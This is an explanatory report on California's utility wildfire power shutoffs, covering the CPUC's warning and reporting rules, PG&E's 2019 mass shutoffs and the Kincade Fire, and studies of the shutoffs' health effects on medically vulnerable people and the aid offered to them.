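The warnings must include an estimated start time, duration and time of restoration. Edison and SDG&E objected that an estimated duration could mislead people if the weather changed. The Commission required the estimate anyway, but allowed utilities to give customers a range and offered two to seven days as an example. A family given a range that wide would know to prepare for a long outage, but the range wouldn't help them decide whether to leave home.

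Public safety partners also receive a digital map of the area. Customers should get warnings through several channels, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and in Korean and Russian where many people speak them. Later rulings, including the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021), changed and added to the 2019 guidelines.

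### What utilities owe Medical Baseline customers

Before these guidelines, PG&E had already tried to confirm that its Medical Baseline customers received its warnings. Its figures for the October 2018 shutoff add up to about 2,500 of these customers losing power. If one of them did not answer a call, reply to a text or open an email, staff kept calling and then sent someone to the home.

The 2019 guidelines require utilities to keep these customers' contact details up to date and let them choose how to receive warnings. Utilities must also tell emergency responders or local governments how many Medical Baseline customers are in the area, but do not have to share names.

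Utilities must have a plan for notifying people with disabilities and others who may need extra help, "up to and including in-person notification". Utilities should also aim to confirm that the warning has reached people who need electricity to stay alive. The Commission did not list which customers must get a visit.

Medical Baseline customers, such as a household with a ventilator, were entitled to more attempts at contact, but the Commission did not give them an earlier warning or a right to a battery or generator. It left the question of backup power for vulnerable people to the next phase of the proceeding.

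### The post-event report

The deadline for the report is still 10 business days, as in the 2012 rules. The utility must now also send a copy to the main local emergency agency, and anyone affected has 15 days to comment. Under ESRB-8 and the 2019 guidelines together, the report must cover:

- the reasons for the shutoff, the alternatives considered and other steps taken to reduce the fire risk
- the time, place, duration and number of customers affected
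- any wind damage to overhead lines
- every notice, with its timing and method, and the reasons for any missed targets
- attempts to confirm contact with vulnerable customers, and how many succeeded
- whether the utility used switches to limit the outage to a smaller area
- how the utility decided that the benefit outweighed the risks to public safety
- the steps and timing of restoration
- complaints, claims, lessons learned and any suggested changes to the rules

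The requirement to compare benefits with risks brought back part of the test SDG&E had failed in 2009, but a utility now had to explain its reasoning only after cutting the power.

The reports were also likely to cover the benefits of a shutoff better than the harm. A utility had to report a branch found on a dead wire, which suggests that the shutoff prevented a fire, but it had no equivalent duty to find out whether anyone's oxygen machine had stopped. Consumer and disability advocates asked the Commission to require a list of all known cases in which a shutoff had hurt someone, but the Commission did not include this in the new requirements.

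The Mussey Grade Road Alliance pointed out that the Commission's safety staff had so far reviewed only one of the reports. Communications companies wanted a formal ruling on every shutoff. The Commission agreed that it needed to review whether each shutoff was reasonable, but put off deciding what criteria to use and whether to hold formal proceedings.

### Early warnings and accurate warnings

People need time to charge batteries, move medicines or arrange somewhere to stay, but forecasts are less reliable further ahead. If a utility warns customers as soon as the chance of a shutoff reaches 30 percent, about 70 percent of those warnings will be false alarms, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If it waits for 90 percent, most warnings will be correct, but some people will have only a few hours to prepare.

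PG&E's two events in 2018 illustrate both problems. In October, PG&E sent its first message to customers about 22 hours ahead, which would have missed the 24-hour target adopted the next year. To warn public safety partners 48 hours ahead, it would have had to contact them on Friday, before its forecast called for a shutoff. In November, it started warning customers two days ahead, and all 70,000 of those warnings proved unnecessary.

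Even the October warnings included many false alarms. About 37,000 of the 97,000 customers kept their power. Many of them had probably received a message on Sunday afternoon saying that PG&E had cut the power or soon would, because it sent almost as many of those messages as it had sent in its first round of warnings. PG&E did not start telling these customers that it had cancelled their shutoff until 10 a.m. on Monday, two hours after the all-clear.

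The Center for Accessible Technology, which represents people with disabilities, supported early notice but warned that false alarms could lead customers to spend money on precautions repeatedly and grow tired of the alerts. The Commission shared this concern and said that warning people too early could leave them confused or indifferent. To address this, its timetable calls for telling emergency agencies first and sending several messages as the forecast becomes clearer.

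The right time to warn someone also depends on how much a late warning could harm them. A healthy family that prepares for a shutoff that never happens has wasted an evening and some money, while a person on a ventilator who hears too late may not be able to get to a hospital. That is a good reason to warn the person on the ventilator earlier, even if more of those warnings turn out to be false alarms. The Commission's own Office of Safety Advocates had proposed notifying Medical Baseline customers four days ahead and the general public two days ahead, but the Commission set the same 24-to-48-hour target for both.

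## October and November 2019: millions of people without power

PG&E's first shutoff, in October 2018, cut off about 60,000 customers. A year later the company cut off about 12 times as many at once, under notice rules that were four months old. From October 2 to November 26, 2019, the three utilities carried out 13 shutoffs affecting 2,153,906 customers, including 76,978 who depended on electricity for medical needs, according to the CPUC's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021). About nine tenths of the affected customers were PG&E's.

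The total can include the same customer more than once, because the Commission counted an account each time a utility cut it off. Nobody counted the people affected, but the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) estimated their number by multiplying the number of customers by 2.5, according to the map in its *October 2019 PSPS Events* (2019). The table below applies that multiplier to the Commission's figures for the larger shutoffs.

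| Utility | Dates | Customers | Counties | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | October 9 to 12 | 735,440 | 35 | 1,840,000 |
| PG&E | October 23 to 25 | 178,800 | 17 | 447,000 |
| PG&E | October 26 to November 1 | 967,700 | 30 | 2,420,000 |
| PG&E | November 20 to 21 | 49,000 | 15 | 123,000 |
| Edison | October 2 to 12 | 23,824 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Edison | October 21 to 26 | 31,386 | 6 | 78,000 |
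| Edison | October 27 to November 4 | 126,364 | 10 | 316,000 |
| SDG&E | October 20 to November 1 | 27,703 | 1 | 69,000 |

Southern California Edison's *Amended SCE PSPS Post Event Report* (2019) dates the event from October 21, when the company warned local agencies about a coming storm, which makes the outages look longer than they were. The company did not expect to cut any power before 3 a.m. on October 24. It considered shutoffs in eleven counties and carried them out in six.

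### October 9 to 12: the first mass shutoff

PG&E cut off power to 11,609 customers in three counties on October 5 and 6. On October 8 it announced another shutoff that it expected to affect nearly 800,000 customers in parts of 34 counties. YubaNet (2019) reported that this shutoff would begin just after midnight in the north of the state and continue in stages as the wind arrived.

Gusts reached 77 mph in Sonoma County and 75 mph in Contra Costa County, according to a PG&E fact sheet that Lost Coast Outpost published. The red flag warning covered areas with 2.1 million PG&E customers, and the company left roughly two thirds of them connected. It said it restored power to the "vast majority" of the others within 48 hours.

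The fact sheet put the number of customers cut off at 738,000, compared with the Commission's 735,440, and a later Commission ruling used 729,000. PG&E (2019) explained in its report on the next large shutoff that it keeps correcting its counts for several weeks, partly to remove customers who lost power for another reason, such as wind damage outside the shutoff area. The number of people affected is much less certain than the number of customers. The CPUC (2019) estimated that it was 2 million.

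PG&E's alerts told customers to go to its website to look up an address, see outage maps and find advice. The site was down or barely working for most of the shutoff. According to the CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021), which led to a fine, the company had run simulations and split its servers between two data centers. But it had prepared for a shutoff of about the size it had handled before, and it had not tested the servers that held the site's fixed content.

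PG&E blamed "unprecedented" traffic for the website's problems. Most of it came from customers the company had just told to visit the site, so a surge was easy to foresee. PG&E put up a temporary site and kept the public informed through news briefings and social media. It also improved the main site, which held up during the larger shutoff later that month.

Local governments had planned to use the address tool to find out which of their buildings would lose power. Without it, they could not easily decide where to send staff and equipment. They also had to answer questions from residents who couldn't load PG&E's site. San José set up its own page, with translations into Spanish and Vietnamese. The Center for Accessible Technology said many people with disabilities could not use PG&E's site even when it was running.

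The outage maps were also wrong. PG&E had added a margin around the areas it planned to cut off, which overstated their size by as much as 20 percent. The guidelines called for "the most accurate and specific information possible". PG&E replied that Cal OES had asked for maps of this kind and that the maps carried a notice that they showed only "a general outline". But the local governments said the company told them about the margin only if they asked for more information.

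A margin on the outage map does little harm to a household, which may charge a few batteries unnecessarily. But a county has to divide a limited number of generators and staff among its buildings, and a map that is 20 percent too large leads it to send some of them to the wrong place. Emergency managers spent time preparing facilities that PG&E never intended to cut off. For part of the shutoff, public safety partners also could not access the portals for downloading more detailed data.

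The Commission also faulted PG&E for delays in working with local governments to identify critical facilities (Larson, 2021, *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety*). At the end of October, Carmel Angelo, the chief executive of Mendocino County, complained that the lack of communication was a bigger problem than the shutoffs.

### Customers who got no warning

The Commission's charges against PG&E included how many customers it had cut off without advance notice in each of its three largest shutoffs.

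| Shutoff | Customers without notice | Share of those cut off | Medical Baseline customers without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9 to 12 | 23,000 | 3.2% | 500 |
| October 23 to 25 | 1,900 | 1.1% | 15 |
| October 26 to November 1 | 28,600 | 3.0% | 700 |

The final ruling rounded the totals to about 50,000 customers and 1,100 Medical Baseline customers who were not warned. Most people did receive a warning, but those PG&E missed in early October were unlikely to learn about the shutoff from the company's website. A household with a ventilator could lose power with no time to find a battery.

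PG&E's extra efforts to reach Medical Baseline customers seem to have helped. When the company decided to cut power on October 23, all but 59 of about 8,000 had confirmed receiving the warning. In the much larger shutoff that followed, PG&E still failed to reach about 2 percent of its Medical Baseline customers, compared with 3 percent of customers overall.

The utilities argued that the May 2019 guidelines had left them too little time to prepare. The CPUC replied that it had been building on a framework from 2009 and 2012. That reply is stronger against SDG&E than against PG&E and Edison, which had been under the rules for little more than a year. The CPUC also acknowledged that it had not addressed shutoffs on this scale before late 2019. Even so, PG&E should have known without a new rule that its website had to work when customers needed it.

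### October 23 to 25: a smaller shutoff in four stages

PG&E timed the next shutoff to follow the wind from region to region. It began at 1:54 p.m. on October 23 in the Sierra foothills, where about 142,000 customers lost power. At 2:15 p.m. it reached the North Bay and Mendocino, north of San Francisco, and cut off about 34,000 customers there. About 1,000 customers in San Mateo County and 33 in Kern County lost power after midnight. The company restored the last circuit at 6:20 p.m. on October 25, a little over 52 hours after the first cut.

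PG&E kept the power on for about 93,000 customers by switching off only some segments of 66 circuits. Otherwise, the shutoff would have been about 50% larger. PG&E also ran four temporary microgrids, small networks that can operate separately from the main grid, in parts of Angwin, Placerville, Calistoga and Grass Valley. Together they could serve about 5,200 customers.

### The Kincade Fire

A fire started in the hills northeast of Geyserville, in Sonoma County, at 9:24 p.m. on October 23, about seven hours after PG&E began switching off local lines in the North Bay. A 230,000-volt PG&E transmission line that was still live had failed nearby. In July 2020, Cal Fire concluded that the company's transmission equipment had caused the fire.

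The Kincade Fire had burned about 16,000 acres by the end of the next day. It more than doubled in size between October 26 and 27, when a stronger windstorm arrived. By the time firefighters contained it on November 6, it had burned 77,758 acres, destroyed 374 buildings and injured four people.

The line was on because PG&E used different tests for local distribution lines and high-voltage transmission lines. It switched off the distribution lines in the area of dangerous weather, except for segments it could safely leave on. It assessed each transmission line separately, using the forecast wind, the company's fire potential index, the type of tower or pole, the line's history of outages and recent inspections. PG&E reported that about 67 transmission lines in the area scored below its risk threshold and that it left them in service. Given this procedure, the line near Geyserville was presumably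 one of them.

Transmission lines warranted separate treatment because switching one off can black out distant towns. On the same day, PG&E left a 60,000-volt line between Windsor and Healdsburg in service because crews had already dealt with the vegetation near it, and Healdsburg kept its power. Switching off every transmission line in the area would have cut power to many more people, and only one of those lines is known to have started a major fire.

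However, the method depended on PG&E knowing the condition of its equipment. If inspectors missed a weak part, the line would get a better score than it should and stay on in the wind. PG&E had less reason than most utilities to trust its inspections, because one of its transmission lines had started the Camp Fire less than a year earlier.

The fire also shows that people can suffer both a blackout and a wildfire when a utility shuts off only some of its lines. Residents near Geyserville lost their electricity, but a high-voltage line that PG&E had left on started a fire that drove them from their homes and became the largest in California that year. Cutting power to the local lines may still have prevented other fires. PG&E's patrols later found fallen trees and broken wires on circuits it had switched off elsewhere in Sonoma County, any of which might have started another fire if the power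 had been on.

### October 26 to November 1: two storms in a week

By October 26, PG&E expected its next shutoff to affect 940,000 customers in 36 counties, about 90,000 more customers than it had previously forecast, according to its *Potential PSPS Impact Zone Expands by 90,000 Customers* (2019). PG&E cut power to the first circuit at 4 p.m. that day. Its *PSPS Update* reported gusts above 100 mph in Sonoma County.

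The wind lasted about 36 hours in some places, and a second storm was due on October 29. In many areas, the all-clear for the first storm came only about 24 hours before PG&E had to start cutting power for the second. That left roughly 12 hours of daylight for patrols and repairs. Some customers briefly got power back before losing it again, while others had none from the start of the first storm to the end of the second.

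PG&E (2019) told the Commission that the average outage lasted about 55 hours. The company restored the last circuit at 5:20 p.m. on November 1, six days after it had cut the first. Restoration took this long even though PG&E had 46 helicopters and more than 7,200 people working on it. A utility that plans for one storm at a time may not finish its patrols before the next one arrives. PG&E listed fatigue among its emergency center staff as one of the problems it needed to fix.

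Published counts for this week vary more than for any other shutoff. PG&E's final report gives 941,217 customers, 34,618 of them Medical Baseline, and counts each customer once even if both storms affected them. On November 1, the company announced a combined figure of "nearly 1.1 million", which probably included some customers twice. The Commission's table gives 967,700, and its ruling on PG&E's conduct says that the shutoffs affected about 975,000 at one point.

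PG&E had expected to cut off about 935,000 customers in the first storm and 596,000 in the second, so hundreds of thousands must have been in the path of both. The Commission's single figure of 967,700 for both storms is too low to include all of them twice. The Commission's total of 2.15 million for the autumn is therefore probably an undercount by its own method.

News outlets reported at the time that more than 3 million people across the state had no power on October 27. If each customer represents 2.5 people, the late-October shutoffs by all three utilities affected about 2.8 million people, not all at the same time. The 3 million figure is probably somewhat too high, but 2.5 people per customer is too rough an estimate to confirm that.

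The shutoff could have been much larger. PG&E isolated segments of 272 circuits, which it said spared about 533,000 customers. It also looked for ways around the transmission lines it meant to cut:

- Near Santa Rosa, it isolated the dangerous part of a 115,000-volt line, which kept about 20,000 customers connected.
- On the Central Coast, it supplied a substation from other lines, which did the same for about 40,000.
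- Near Half Moon Bay, it went ahead and cut a line, because few additional customers would lose power and it could put a generator at the highway tunnel that the line served.

PG&E and the state's grid operator also studied how power would flow once the selected lines were off. As a result, PG&E added 13 transmission lines to the first shutoff and 23 to the second.

### Phones, water and emergency services

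Hundreds of mobile phone sites went out of service during the late-October shutoffs, according to the Federal Communications Commission. The average outage lasted 55 hours. Telephone companies had warned in 2009 that the batteries at their network sites would start to run down within hours.

Larson reported that the Commission later listed network failures and poorly coordinated backup power among the shortcomings of PG&E's shutoffs. The town council of Acton, a rural community served by Edison, raised similar concerns. It told the Commission that phone service in such places could disappear within a few hours of a shutoff, and that many rural residents get their water from wells with electric pumps, so they can lose their water along with their power.

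In Sonoma County, phones and lights failed while people were trying to escape a fire. Authorities ordered about 90,000 people to leave on October 26, as PG&E was cutting power for the first storm. By the next day, evacuation orders and warnings covered about 190,000 people in the county's largest evacuation, and many of them fled in the dark. SDG&E's opponents had warned of this danger in 2009.

The shutoffs disrupted water and transport too. Some areas that rely on pumping stations restricted water use. The commuter railway that serves Sonoma and Marin counties cancelled its trains on October 28 and 29 because its road crossings had no power. It resumed some service on October 30 and let passengers ride free.

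About 5,800 critical customers were in the area of the first late-October storm. Most had to rely on their own backup power or go without electricity, because PG&E reserved its emergency generators for places where a failed or missing backup system endangered the public. These places included water treatment and pumping plants, medical centers, 911 dispatch centers, homes for older people, a fire department and a prison. During the shutoff of October 23 to 25, PG&E had also supplied generators to a hospital and to a county's emergency operations center, which was supposed to coordinate the local response.

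A facility with a generator would still have needed more than two days of fuel to get through an average outage. Early notice could help a great deal. The Space Sciences Laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, heard about the first mass shutoff on October 7 and immediately began preparing. Its mission control center ran on backup power during the shutoff while overseeing the deployment of a newly launched satellite.

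The Commission considered several of these failures when preparing its next guidelines, including the difficulty of warning people when phone networks were down and the question of which transport routes needed backup power, according to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Phase 2 Updated and Additional Guidelines for De-Energization* (2020).

### November 20 and after

PG&E's last shutoff of the year began on November 20 and ended the next day. News reports on the first day said about 450,000 people would lose power. The Commission later put the number at 49,000 customers in 15 counties, or roughly 120,000 people. Edison carried out two more small shutoffs that month. The first cut off 49 customers in three counties, and the second, which ended on November 26, affected 1,192 customers in five.

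## Harm to medically vulnerable people

Backup batteries for medical equipment seldom last as long as a shutoff. *Preventing Wildfires with Power Outages* (PSE Healthy Energy, 2021) reports that shutoffs between 2013 and 2020 lasted 41 hours on average. One in ten lasted more than 92 hours, and the longest lasted nearly a week. According to *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo et al., 2026), the backup batteries generally run for less than 12 hours. Those for oxygen concentrators, which extract oxygen from room air for people with damaged lungs, often run for only 3 to 4 hours.

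### What stops working

Many oxygen users have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that narrows the airways. More than a tenth of people with COPD need oxygen long term. Others rely on a nebulizer, which turns medicine into a mist, or on a ventilator. During a shutoff, someone who cannot breathe without a ventilator must find another source of power before its battery runs out.

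Insulin and some other medicines gradually spoil without refrigeration. A powered wheelchair that runs down can strand its user at home, which is especially dangerous if a fire breaks out. People also lose air conditioning, fans and air filters. Pharmacies and dialysis centers may close. People who run a portable generator in the wrong place can poison themselves with carbon monoxide.

Unplanned outages make people ill. In New York State, hospital admissions for COPD rose by 30 percent on the day of a power outage. Most people get a warning before a planned shutoff, which should make it safer, but a warning doesn't help much if someone has no spare battery and nowhere to go.

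### The death of Robert Mardis

The best-known death during a shutoff is that of Robert Mardis, 67, who was staying at his daughter's home in Pollock Pines, El Dorado County. PG&E cut the power there at about 3:30 a.m. on October 9, 2019, at the start of its first mass shutoff. The cut stopped the machine that was pushing air through a mask to keep Mardis's airways open as he slept. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man, 67, died 12 minutes after PG&E cut power* (2019), he got up to reach his portable oxygen machine, collapsed and died 12 minutes after the power went off. His daughter said it happened too fast for the family to get to their generator.

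The county performed an autopsy two days later. The El Dorado County Sheriff's Office's *Coroner Investigation* (2019) gives the cause of death as severe coronary artery atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. It notes that Mardis also had COPD, states that the outage "was not the cause of death," and closes the case. His daughter accepted that he had been seriously ill but told the Los Angeles Times that his death "happened sooner than it was supposed to."

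In 2021, PSE Healthy Energy still used Mardis's death as its example of how shutoffs can kill, and did not mention the coroner's finding. That was a mistake, since the only official investigation had reached the opposite conclusion. But the autopsy doesn't fully resolve his daughter's concern, because it identified the disease that killed him but could not show whether he would have lived longer if the machine had kept running and he had stayed in bed. One death can't establish how dangerous shutoffs are, so researchers have turned to hospital records.

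### Hospital visits by the same patients

Wilner and colleagues studied emergency department visits and unplanned hospital admissions among Californians aged 20 and over from 2013 to 2019. Their data included 6.7 million visits for breathing problems, about 516,000 of them for COPD.

They compared each patient only with himself or herself, which rules out the effect of differences between people, such as age or smoking. If someone went to the hospital on a Monday in October, the researchers checked whether that person's zip code had a shutoff that day and on the other Mondays of the same October. If shutoffs had no effect, they should be no more common on the days of hospital visits than on the comparison days.

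The researchers sorted shutoffs into three equal groups by the number of customers without power in the zip code, and called shutoffs in the top group, which left more than 593 customers without power, severe. They report their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one situation by its odds in another. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

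When an event is rare, an odds ratio of 1.06 means almost exactly a 6 percent increase. For example, if 100 of an area's million adults go to the hospital with breathing trouble on an ordinary day, the odds for any one adult are 100 to 999,900. An odds ratio of 1.06 raises those odds to 106 to 999,900, so about 106 people would go.

| Same-day exposure, compared with no shutoff and no wildfire smoke | Odds ratio, all respiratory visits | Odds ratio, COPD visits |
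|---|---|---|
| Severe shutoff alone | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 1.29 (1.15 to 1.44) |
| Severe shutoff with 10 micrograms of smoke particles per cubic meter | 1.16 (1.10 to 1.22) | 1.37 (1.19 to 1.58) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimate is. The COPD figure is the more worrying one. COPD accounted for about 8 of every 100 respiratory visits in the study, and an odds ratio of 1.29 would raise those 8 to a little over 10. COPD would therefore account for roughly a third of the six extra visits in the example. The link was stronger among COPD patients aged 65 and over.

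The increase for COPD is very close to the 30 percent that researchers found in New York, where the outages came without warning. The two studies counted different kinds of hospital visit, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that advance notice has protected people with COPD.

Smoke and a shutoff together raised the odds of a respiratory visit more than their separate effects would predict. Smoke at this level raised the odds by about 1 percent without a shutoff, and a shutoff without smoke raised them by about 6 percent. If these effects simply multiplied, the combined increase would be about 7 percent, but it was 16 percent. One plausible reason is that people can't run an air filter during a shutoff. The evidence for this extra effect was weaker for COPD alone.

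The study found no link between shutoffs and visits for heart disease or psychiatric problems. Mild and moderate shutoffs had no measurable effect on any kind of visit. Small shutoffs could still be harmful, because in a zip code where 50 customers lose power, nearly all the residents still have it, and their hospital visits would hide any increase among the few who don't.

The length of a shutoff also made no measurable difference. Almost every shutoff lasted longer than an oxygen concentrator's battery, so if the danger comes from batteries running down, the harm may already have happened before an outage reaches its second day. The researchers also measured duration poorly, because they had to assume that everyone on a circuit lost power for the whole event, although utilities often restore some customers early.

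Wilner and colleagues adjusted for temperature but not for wind or humidity. The wind that prompts a shutoff can also raise dust that irritates the lungs, so the weather may have caused some of the extra visits. The study also left out children and deaths outside the hospital, such as a death at home when a ventilator stopped.

### Emergency visits by county

*Emergency Department Visits During the Fall 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoff Events* (Harding, Berman and colleagues, 2026) compared counties instead of patients. The researchers calculated the daily rate of emergency visits in each of the 56 California counties that have an emergency department, over the 77 days from September 15 to November 30, 2019. They adjusted for temperature, rain, wind and the day of the week. Shutoffs affected 497 of the 4,312 county-days, which the researchers divided into four groups by the share of households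 without power.

In the most affected group, the equivalent of more than 17 percent of households had no power for a full day. On those days, people aged 65 and over made 15 more emergency visits per 100,000 than usual (confidence interval about 9 to 21), an increase of roughly a tenth over their average of about 146. Visits by children under five did not change.

Among people of all ages, emergency visits rose by 2.5 per 100,000 on the worst days, an increase that could be due to chance. Visits involving respiratory illness, heart disease, injury, or mental and behavioral disorders each rose by about 2 per 100,000, and those increases were statistically significant. They add up to more than the overall rise partly because a single visit can count under several diagnoses. People with minor complaints may also have put off going, which would have reduced the overall rise.

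Less extensive shutoffs did not increase visits for any of the four diagnoses. In one of the middle groups, total visits fell, perhaps because patients went to hospitals in neighboring counties that still had power.

This study's main problem is that it did not adjust for wildfires. Harding and colleagues left them out because shutoffs exist to prevent fires, which makes fire part of the effect they wanted to measure. That would make sense if shutoffs were the only link between the two, but the same wind leads to both. In late October 2019, Sonoma County had a huge shutoff, the Kincade Fire and a mass evacuation at once. Smoke or the evacuation probably caused some of the county's emergency room visits, which the study would attribute to the shutoff.

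### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found more respiratory visits during large shutoffs and no clear effect from small ones. Their results differ for heart and mental health visits, most likely because they counted diagnoses differently. Wilner and colleagues used only the main diagnosis for each visit, whereas Harding and colleagues' county study included secondary ones. If a woman with heart disease fell in the dark and broke her wrist, only the county study would count her visit as a heart visit. In that study, a rise in visits by frail older people for any reason would therefore look like a rise in heart disease.

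Wilner's team separated out the effect of smoke and used the patient's home zip code, which matches the area of the actual outage much more closely than the hospital's county does. Its result on heart disease is therefore the more believable of the two. The county study, however, adjusted for wind and still found a respiratory increase, so weather is less likely to explain all of Wilner's result.

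The lack of a psychiatric effect in the patient study is weaker evidence because most distress never leads to an emergency visit. Harding and colleagues cite a survey of Sonoma County residents after the 2019 shutoffs, in which caregivers described people with dementia becoming confused and agitated. A parent said the change in routine had been bad for a child with autism.

### Road crashes

*The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes* (Harding, Tarr and colleagues, 2025) found no increase in crashes during shutoffs, even though traffic signals fail when the power goes off. The study used police records of 104,627 crashes in all 58 counties over the same 77 days of 2019. The crash rate was 7 percent lower on the days with the most customers without power than on days with no shutoff.

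The apparent decrease may only mean that people drove less. In the 41 counties with traffic detectors, the number of crashes per mile driven on freeways did not change significantly. Drivers may also have slowed down, and some traffic signals have backup batteries that last four to eight hours.

A few dark intersections could have become much more dangerous without changing the county's total, and freeways have no traffic signals. But the study does make a large overall rise in crashes unlikely, and such a rise was one of the more plausible ways for shutoffs to hurt otherwise healthy people.

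### Shutoffs in hot weather

Most shutoffs happen in autumn, when losing air conditioning is seldom dangerous. In *De-energization as maladaptation*, Burrows, McConnell and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions among the 23 shutoffs between October 2021 and September 2024. In six, at least some customers without power were in places where the temperature reached 32°C (about 90°F). The researchers estimated that this affected 5,523 customers, about 3 percent of those who lost power in the period.

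Summer temperatures of 90°F are ordinary in much of inland California. When the researchers looked instead for unusually hot days, the number of affected neighborhood outages fell from 52 to 14. The highest temperature in a shutoff area was about 109°F (43°C), on September 7, 2024. Each of the six shutoffs took at least a day to end completely, and four occurred in the first nine months of 2024.

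People in these hot areas were more vulnerable to heat than people in places that had no shutoffs. About 24 percent were 65 or older, compared with 16 percent, and about 10 percent lived in mobile homes, compared with 3 percent. Mobile homes can be deadly in a heat wave. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they house 5 percent of residents but account for nearly 30 percent of indoor heat deaths.

Burrows and colleagues measured who was at risk from the shutoffs but not who fell ill, so their study cannot show whether the shutoffs hurt anyone. They also had no data on fast-trip outages, which affected far more customers than the shutoffs did over the same years and give people on oxygen no chance to prepare.

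### Which communities lose power

Burrows and colleagues also found that neighborhoods with shutoffs were less socially vulnerable overall than the rest of the state, on an index that combines income, age, disability, language, housing and similar measures. *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*, a 2023 working paper by Vilgalys, seems to suggest the opposite. Vilgalys matched shutoffs from 2013 to 2021 to about 5,000 circuits and scored each circuit from 0 to 100 on two scales, one for social and economic disadvantage and one combining rates of asthma, heart disease and low birth weight.

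During red flag warnings, PG&E and SDG&E cut power more often on circuits in poorer areas, while Edison cut it less often on those circuits. The differences were modest. A circuit ten points higher on the disadvantage scale was very roughly 10 percent more likely to lose power. SDG&E also cut power more often in less healthy areas, while PG&E cut it less often there. After Vilgalys adjusted for weather and population, Edison showed no significant difference by health, and the other patterns largely remained.

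The two studies can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Burrows's team compared shutoff areas with the whole state, including poor city neighborhoods where safety shutoffs almost never happen. Vilgalys compared circuits that belonged to the same company and were under a fire warning. Areas that lose power can be better off than California as a whole even if, among areas under a fire warning, the poorer ones lose it more often.

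This does not prove that the companies treated poor customers unfairly. Vilgalys could not observe the condition of the lines or estimate how much damage a fire would have done in each place. On PG&E's network, lines in poorer areas also started more fires, so the company may have had good reason to switch them off. The question would then be whether it had maintained those lines as well as the others.

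Vilgalys also found a possible flaw in how Edison estimated the harm of a shutoff. The company assumed that every outage would last the same amount of time, but its outages of more than 24 hours tended to occur on circuits in poorer areas. Its estimates therefore understated the harm of shutoffs in those areas.

### How many people Medical Baseline misses

Utilities find most medically vulnerable customers through the Medical Baseline discount, so they can miss anyone who needs a warning but has not applied. According to PG&E's *2026 Access and Functional Needs (AFN) Plan for Public Safety Power Shutoff* (2026), the company had 250,715 Medical Baseline customers at the end of June 2026, about 11,000 more than at the start of the year.

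PG&E also counts customers in high-risk fire areas who are outside its Medical Baseline program but have told the company about a medical need. The count includes 30,774 customers with medical equipment at home and 4,593 with assistive technology, with some in both groups. Judging from the company's other figures, roughly 65,000 Medical Baseline customers live in these areas, about two for every customer outside the program who reports having medical equipment. Some of that equipment may not be vital, but the count omits anyone who hasn't told PG&E about a device.

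Statewide estimates do not establish how many Californians depend on electricity for medical reasons. Harding and colleagues report that in 2019, more than 176,000 Californians on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, relied on powered equipment or essential care services. That is fewer than PG&E's Medical Baseline enrollment alone. But Medicare leaves out most younger people, and Medical Baseline also covers conditions that require extra heating or cooling, so neither figure can be used to check the other. Wilner and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.4 percent of Californians have COPD. If a tenth of them use oxygen, that would be well over 100,000 people.

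In September 2024, the utilities asked the Commission to approve a study of how many customers qualify for Medical Baseline. Other decisions about these customers depend on that number, but the Commission was still reviewing the request at the end of June 2026.

PG&E has a second list for people who don't qualify for the first or haven't applied to it. A customer can declare that someone in the home has an illness that could become life-threatening without power, and PG&E will send someone to ring the doorbell if the customer doesn't respond to its shutoff warnings. In high-risk areas, 9,683 customers were on this list in June 2026. The listing expires after a year unless the customer renews it.

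Tenants can be harder to find because the landlord may hold the account. PG&E had 2,696 Medical Baseline tenants in buildings with a shared meter. Anyone can sign up for alerts about a particular address, but only if they know the service exists.

### Aid in 2026

A battery is the most useful thing a utility can give someone with a medical device. PG&E and its partners have delivered about 28,180 portable batteries since 2020 to customers on its two lists. About 74,500 people on those lists live in high-risk areas, so at most about 38 percent of them could have received one. The true share is lower because some recipients have since moved or died. The company has also given out nearly 2,000 small refrigerators and about 900 insulin coolers since 2022.

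The battery program now focuses on people who have had at least one safety shutoff or three fast-trip outages since 2024. Between April and June 2026, it assessed 741 customers and delivered 115 batteries.

Batteries large enough to power a whole house have reached fewer people. PG&E has installed about 4,700 for free for poor or medically vulnerable customers who have frequent fast-trip outages. A state program paid for 4,494 more in Medical Baseline homes in PG&E's area, but its fund for these households closed to new applicants at the end of 2025. Other customers can get $300 toward a generator or battery, or $500 if their income is low.

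During a shutoff, two partners handle most requests for help. One is 211, a telephone service that connects people with local charities and agencies. The other is Disability Disaster Access and Resources, a program that local disability centers run for PG&E. Both can pay for hotels, food, fuel and accessible transport.

PG&E carried out two shutoffs in the second quarter of 2026, beginning on May 17 and June 10. The disability program contacted or helped 1,623 people who rely on power, and 211 assisted about 200. Between them, they paid for 17 hotel stays, 74 food vouchers and 11 gas cards. The disability program delivered five batteries, and neither partner provided any rides. These small numbers are hard to interpret because few people may have needed a hotel, or many may have needed one but never learned that they could ask.

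Far more people used the community resource centers, where visitors can charge devices and get water and information. PG&E opened six in May and nine in June, and counted 2,317 visits. Thirteen of the 15 were outdoors. An outdoor center is a poor place for someone with COPD to spend the day if the air is smoky, and it doesn't help people who can't leave home.

### Objections from disability advocates

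Advocates meet the utilities regularly, and PG&E publishes notes of the meetings. In June 2026, the California Foundation for Independent Living Centers, which represents the local disability centers, said that many people besides oxygen users need batteries and that the utilities should better understand whom they are trying to reach. The State Council on Developmental Disabilities wanted the utilities to judge their work by more than how much aid they hand out.

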